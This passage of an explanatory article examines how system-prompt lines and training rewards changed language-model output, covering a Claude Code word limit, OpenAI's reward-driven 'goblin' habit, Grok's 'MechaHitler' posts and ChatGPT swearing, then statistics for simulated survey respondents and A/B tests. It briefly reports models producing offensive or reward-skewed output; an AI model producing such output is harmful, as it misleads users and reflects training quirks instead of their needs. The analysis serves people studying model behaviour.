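A milder incident in 2026 shows what a company can learn by removing lines from a system prompt one at a time. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes a line it added on 16 April to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The line limited the text between tool calls (the steps in which the model opens a file or runs a program) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

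After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with individual lines removed. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. One of many tests may show a drop by chance, but that is less likely when the drop appears in two models. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, the same complication as in the hypothetical table above.

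No one could have identified the line from the complaints alone. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had also lowered the tool's default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Together the three problems looked like a general decline. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

### How goblins entered ChatGPT's answers

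The change in ChatGPT was slower. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains why its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses to users who had selected the Nerdy personality.

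The Nerdy system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" that would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

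```
Nerdy            66.7 / 2.5   =  26.7
All other        33.3 / 97.5  =  0.342
Ratio            26.7 / 0.342 ≈  78
```

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The prompt may not have caused all of that difference, because users chose the personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games. Comparing responses to the same questions with and without the prompt would remove this problem.

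### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow the personality prompts, with reward signals that scored their answers. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

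That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. With no preference for creatures, about half of the datasets should have leaned each way. The smallest sample that gives 76.2 per cent is 21 datasets, with 16 leaning towards creatures. If the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would lean that way by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

A modest preference in the reward can have a large effect on a model's answers. The formula for preference training given earlier multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for differing from the original model. If mentioning a goblin adds 3β to the reward, the odds of an answer with a goblin rise about twentyfold. OpenAI doesn't say which training formula it used, so this only illustrates how a reward for playfulness could make one playful word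 very common.

### Spread to answers without the prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked creature words during training in samples with and without the prompt to see whether the habit had spread. The frequency of these words rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1 to 3 per cent, the rate without it might have gone from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent.

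This pattern suggests that training made the words more likely in general and left the prompt's effect about the same. For a rare word, multiplying its probability by a fixed factor is nearly the same as adding a fixed amount to its log odds, as in the earlier section's simple model of survey wording. The pattern also means that this stage of training can't have created most of the 78-fold gap, because a ratio doesn't change when both numbers grow by the same proportion. Most of the gap must come from the prompt's wording, earlier training or the choice of users.

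OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, although something else in the same training run could also have caused it. A run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from one model to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
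3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the word.

The fourth step matters most for the spread, because a fine-tuning example that mentions goblins affects the model even if no reward favours goblins at that stage. If the developers leave out the Nerdy prompt when they reuse an answer, the model learns to mention goblins without that prompt. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

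Other researchers have built data for studying this spread on a small scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which examines how trained behaviour carries over between contexts, sampled 10,000 user messages from a public training set. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. They had it answer the messages and kept only the answers that included one. In one answer, a user who asked for the time in Perth received a warning from "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". Unlike the published parts of OpenAI's prompt, this one names goblins, so the data can help explain how a trained word spreads but not why a reward for playfulness favoured that word.

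### Deleting a prompt and undoing training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If answers to former Nerdy users had used "goblin" only as often as all other answers did, total mentions of the word would have dropped by about two thirds, leaving a third that didn't depend on anyone selecting Nerdy. GPT-5.5 then launched without the personality and used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 had.

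Grok's changes were different because they came from its prompt, at least on xAI's account. A model's output distribution depends on its prompt and on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Deleting a line from the prompt doesn't change the weights, so restoring the old prompt restores the old distribution. The May incident fits this well, since it lasted about a day and ended after xAI restored the earlier prompt. The July case is less certain because xAI also made many other changes. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning change the weights, which the model uses with every prompt, so retiring Nerdy could not remove what its training had added.

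To fix the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. Employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the instruction forbids goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also forbids other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. This broader wording addresses one weakness of word bans, which is that a model can replace a banned word with a similar one.

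According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed this instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and OpenAI published its explanation the following week. The explanation includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want it to mention the creatures again. Deleting the instruction therefore brings back the unwanted answers, whereas deleting Grok's instructions was supposed to end them. Testers could also use the command to measure the ban's effect, by running the same coding tasks with and without the ban. The command deletes every line that contains "goblins", so a careful tester would first check that those lines contain only the ban.

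Restoring Grok's prompt did not delete what it had already published, and that output later reached a new model, Grok 4, through web search, without any training on it. Willison (2025) quotes a statement of 15 July in which xAI explained what happened. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

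### Swearing in August 2026

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had started to swear more often, a change that still has no established cause. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a casual conversation about a television series in which the chatbot used the word first. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, relaying a report by Business Insider, mentions a recipe with an expletive in the measurement of sliced green onions. OpenAI declined to comment.

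TechRadar's writer suspects that ChatGPT was matching the tone of the conversation, and some users thought it was copying their own style. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage swearing by default but let the context override this. If ChatGPT was matching users' tone, the case would resemble xAI's instruction to reflect the tone of a post, with much milder results. But OpenAI had also changed the models at about the same time. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, announced an updated model for paying users and a different default model for free users.

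The reports are anecdotes, and people who read that ChatGPT has started swearing are more likely to notice when it does. Sending the same polite and rude conversations to the old and new models would distinguish between the two explanations. If tone matching had become stronger, swearing should rise mainly in the rude conversations. If training had made swear words more common in general, as it did with goblins, swearing should rise by a similar proportion in both kinds of conversation.

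## Simulated survey respondents

Unlike the incidents with Grok and ChatGPT, surveys come with a record of what the answers should have been. A researcher can give a model the profile of someone who took part in a real survey, ask it to answer as that person, and compare its answer with the person's real answer. A model used this way is a simulated respondent, and a collection of them is often called a silicon sample.

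Some companies sell or use such samples because they are faster and cheaper than interviews. The Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). It points to studies, some of them its own, in which AI-generated estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated disagreement. The wording of the prompt can also change the answers without giving the model any new information about the respondents.

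### Agreement with people and fit to the population

A silicon sample can match a population's overall level of support for a policy while getting every individual wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 people support the policy, and a model predicts that the other 50 do. The predicted total is correct, but all 100 individual predictions are wrong. Conversely, if 90 people support the policy and the model predicts that everyone does, it is right about 90 people but misses all the opposition.

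Researchers therefore measure the two things separately. For agreement with individuals on an ordered scale, a common measure is weighted kappa. With the usual quadratic weights, an answer that is two steps off counts four times as much as one that is one step off:

```
weighted kappa  =  1 − MSE / D
D  =  Var(real) + Var(predicted) + (mean real − mean predicted)²
```

MSE is the average squared difference between a person's real and predicted answers. D is what MSE would be if the predictions were unrelated to the real answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for worse-than-chance agreement.

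Researchers often measure fit to the whole distribution with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. They calculate it by finding the share of answers at or below each point of the scale, in both the real and the predicted data, and adding up the absolute differences between the two shares.

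One measure can improve while the other gets worse. In a made-up example, ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 3, and a model predicts their answers once with each of two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for the four people who answered 1 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Predictions for the four people who answered 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3 |
| Predictions for the two people who answered 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
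| Exactly right | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| MSE | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With prompt A, the model predicts a 2 for almost everyone, so shuffling its predictions among the ten people would hardly make them worse. With prompt B, it separates the groups better, but its answers are too high overall. Kappa is more than twice as high with prompt B, although the model gets fewer people right, has a larger squared error and fits the distribution less well.

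### Six prompts about vaccines

A study of real respondents found something similar. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions in the 2022 General Social Survey. One was whether vaccines are safe, with five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The other was how much confidence people had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, with three options.

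Every prompt gave the person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party. The casual version addressed the model as "you" and described the person in sentences. The formal version looked like a survey record, with the profile as a list, and asked for the respondent's answer. Each version put party first, in the middle or last, which made six prompts. Huang and Lee ran each prompt three times per person and used the most common answer.

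They made four comparisons between prompts for each combination of model and question, 24 in total. Kappa rose in 23 of them, and seven of the gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The 23 gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparisons overlap. The table shows changes from the casual prompt with party last, for the question about the government.

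| Model | Formal: kappa | Formal: distance | Formal, party first: kappa | Formal, party first: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.06 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

The formal prompt improved the distribution for two models and worsened it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The change for Claude was equivalent to moving only about 13 of the 340 answers one step in the wrong direction. But it also appeared with two other formal wordings, and it was still significant after the correction when Huang and Lee averaged over the three positions of party. In that average, Claude's squared error rose slightly and its kappa also rose, as in the made-up example.

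A follow-up tested the list layout and the formal wording separately. For Claude, the list reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions by 0.09, while the formal wording increased it by 0.14. Part of that increase may come from asking the model what a respondent answered instead of asking it to answer as that person. When Huang and Lee made this switch in one formal prompt and changed little else, Claude's distance increased by 0.11.

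The gains in kappa may have come from making party more prominent. On this question, 70 per cent of the Democrats in the sample had a great deal of confidence in the government, compared with 18 per cent of the Republicans. A model that gives party more weight can therefore separate the two groups better. Huang and Lee offered this explanation only after seeing the results.

Even so, the language models did not make especially good use of the six facts. With the base prompt, kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. A standard statistical model given the same facts, and tested on people it had not been fitted to, reached 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on the government. The language model did detectably worse than the statistical model in four of the six combinations of language model and question.

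### The missing neutral answers

On vaccine safety, 26 per cent of people neither agreed nor disagreed. With the base prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini for 1 per cent of people and Claude for 5 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, while Claude predicted that 34 per cent would disagree, when only 4 per cent did. Claude's answers were more spread out than people's, so silicon samples don't always understate how much people's views differ. All three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on this question. Claude was off by an average of 1.62 steps for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

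The models do not avoid every middle category. On the question about the government, they put 56 to 86 per cent of people in "only some confidence", which 38 per cent had chosen. That option expresses a view, while "neither agree nor disagree" often means "I don't know". Huang and Lee suggest that the models infer a position from every profile and so miss people who have none. They also cite a Pew comparison in which "not sure" made up 16 per cent of human answers and 4 per cent of simulated ones.

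Asking for a single best guess may also contribute. If everyone had a 26 per cent chance of giving the neutral answer and a higher chance of giving some other one, the best guess would never be neutral. Huang and Lee found much the same distributions when they used single runs instead of the most common answer. But they set the temperature to 0.2, which strongly favours the most likely answer in every run, so this check can't rule out this explanation.

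A prompt can instead ask for the probability of each option. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, using surveys from the United States and Germany and 32 million simulated answers. Making the model choose one option best matched individuals' answers on three of the four surveys. Asking for probabilities best matched the distributions of answers within subgroups, also on three of the four. Researchers may therefore need different prompts for simulating individuals and subgroups.

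The number of questions in a prompt also affects the answers. *QSTN* compared asking 16 questions at once, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with asking each in a new conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, asking them together cut the average distance within subgroups from 14.7 to 13.6 points, but the average error for individuals barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.7.

### Profiles that narrow the answers

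Adding a demographic profile to a prompt can bring a model's answers closer to those of the group described while making them less varied. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Phi-3-mini answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times each, with prompts that described ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. For nine of the ten groups, the profile brought the answers closer to those of real people. But it also reduced the variation in the answers for every group, and even without a profile they varied less than people's.

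The model gave the same answer every time on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group. The paper treats this as a sign that persona prompts reduce a group to a stereotype. However, the model also did this on 10 questions without any profile, and the average across the ten groups was 9.8, so the profiles did not make it more common overall. The drop in variety across all the questions is better evidence of a side effect, though it comes from one small model.

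### When sneakers seem to differ from sneakers

Businesses also use simulated people to compare products and advertisements. They want to find out whether a population prefers one message to another, but a side effect of the wording can look like a preference.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten Mistral and Qwen models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each simulated shopper read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and said whether they would be interested in the product. Helm and Priebe then split 50 paraphrases of this remark into two sets and compared them as if they were different messages. Because both sets paraphrased the same remark, a valid test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference in about 5 per cent of runs. In the worst settings, standard tests found a difference in over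 80 per cent of runs.

One of these was the sign test, which counts how many shoppers said yes more often to set A than to set B. With 50 shoppers, the result counts as a difference if at least 33 lean the same way. If each shopper leaned at random and independently, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

But the shoppers are not independent, because the same model plays all of them and they read the same paraphrases. "I'm considering buying some athletic footwear" might make every shopper a little less likely to say yes than "I want to buy some new trainers" would. Helm and Priebe describe this with a model of the form

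```
log odds of "yes"  =  shopper's usual level
                      +  shift from the paraphrase, shared by all shoppers
                      +  shift from the paraphrase, for this shopper only
```

If set A happens to contain more of the paraphrases that make everyone say yes, most shoppers will lean towards A. The sign test treats their answers as 50 independent pieces of evidence, although they all reflect the same chance difference in wording. Adding shoppers or asking each one more often makes the problem worse, because it measures the effect of that difference more precisely.

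(The paper's equations give matching paraphrases of the two messages the same shift, which would cancel out in the comparison. The explanation works only if each paraphrase has its own shift, as one would expect in the sneaker experiment.)

The shared part doesn't have to be large to produce false differences. Helm and Priebe estimated that it made up 9 to 48 per cent of the variation due to wording in the nine models they could measure. With 50 shoppers, ten paraphrases per set and five repeats, the sign test gave a false difference in 31 per cent of runs even for the model with the smallest shared part.

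### The sign-flipping test

Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats the paraphrases, not the shoppers, as the separate pieces of evidence:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with a paraphrase of message B.
2. For each pair, calculate the share of yes answers to A minus the share of yes answers to B, over all shoppers and repeats.
3. Average these differences over the pairs.
4. Keep or reverse the sign of each difference at random, as if someone had swapped the labels A and B for some pairs, and average again. Repeat this many times.
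5. The p-value is the share of the new averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one. Report a difference if it is 0.05 or less.

If the two messages have the same effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the reversed versions are as plausible as the original data. With 50 shoppers and ten paraphrases per set, this test found a false difference in 2 to 8 per cent of runs for nine of the ten models, while the sign test found one in 31 to 71 per cent. The tenth model always said yes, so neither test could find a difference.

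The test needs at least six pairs of paraphrases to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. Suppose five pairs give differences of 4, 3, 6, 1 and 2 percentage points, all in favour of A, for an average of 3.2. The five signs can be assigned in 32 ways, and only "all positive" and "all negative" give an average at least that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is the smallest that five pairs can give. With six pairs, the smallest is 2/64, or 0.031. If all 50 shoppers leaned towards A, the sign test would give a p-value of about two in a quadrillion for the same answers.

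Helm and Priebe nevertheless report that the test found differences with five paraphrases in up to 67 per cent of runs comparing sneakers with boots. Their procedure draws the signs at random instead of listing all 32 combinations, so an estimated p-value can fall below 0.05 by chance. Listing every combination is better when there are only a few paraphrases.

More paraphrases also make real differences easier to find. With 50 shoppers, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a difference between sneakers and boots in 67 per cent of runs with 20 paraphrases and five repeats, but in only 16 per cent with five paraphrases and 20 repeats. Even a valid test's results apply only to the model that simulated the shoppers. This Mistral model favoured sneakers, while a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots.

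### Why some rewordings seem harmless

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, October 2026) found that rewording a system prompt made little difference when the instruction stayed the same. Three models received some of each person's answers to a survey about new kinds of vehicles and predicted the rest. In a check with 100 people, four wordings of an instruction to answer consistently changed weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between predicted and actual answers, by about 0.03 at most within each model. Kappa fell to between −0.33 and −0.45 with a fifth prompt, which was an instruction to contradict the earlier answers, so the models were not just ignoring the system prompt.

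One likely reason for the stability is that these prompts contained half of each person's own answers, which provide much more information about the person than six demographic facts do. Rewording a prompt changes the responses more when the model has less information or is less capable. When *QSTN* paraphrased survey questions, 66 per cent of the responses from Llama 3.3 70B were fully stable, compared with 16 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

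Another reason is that Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl checked the rewordings only with kappa, which hardly changes when all the answers shift together. Suppose the real and predicted answers have the same distribution, with a variance of 0.56, and kappa is 0.50. If a rewording raises every prediction by a tenth of a step on a fine-grained scale, MSE and D each rise by only 0.01 and kappa falls to 0.496, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 0 to 0.1. Shared shifts of this kind also make the sign test misleading.

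Huang and Lee's results fit this explanation. When they compared two new formal wordings with the original, kappa differed detectably in 1 of 12 comparisons and the Wasserstein distance in 6 of 12. In the casual prompt, giving income as a bracket instead of an exact figure moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety away from the real distribution (by 0.12) and Claude's towards it (by 0.13). Kappa did not change detectably for either model.

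The totals in the vehicle study could therefore have changed even though the kappas were stable. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl found that each model rated some questions systematically too high or too low, but they did not report whether the four wordings affected these errors. They could find out without rerunning the models by calculating the Wasserstein distance for the answers they already have.
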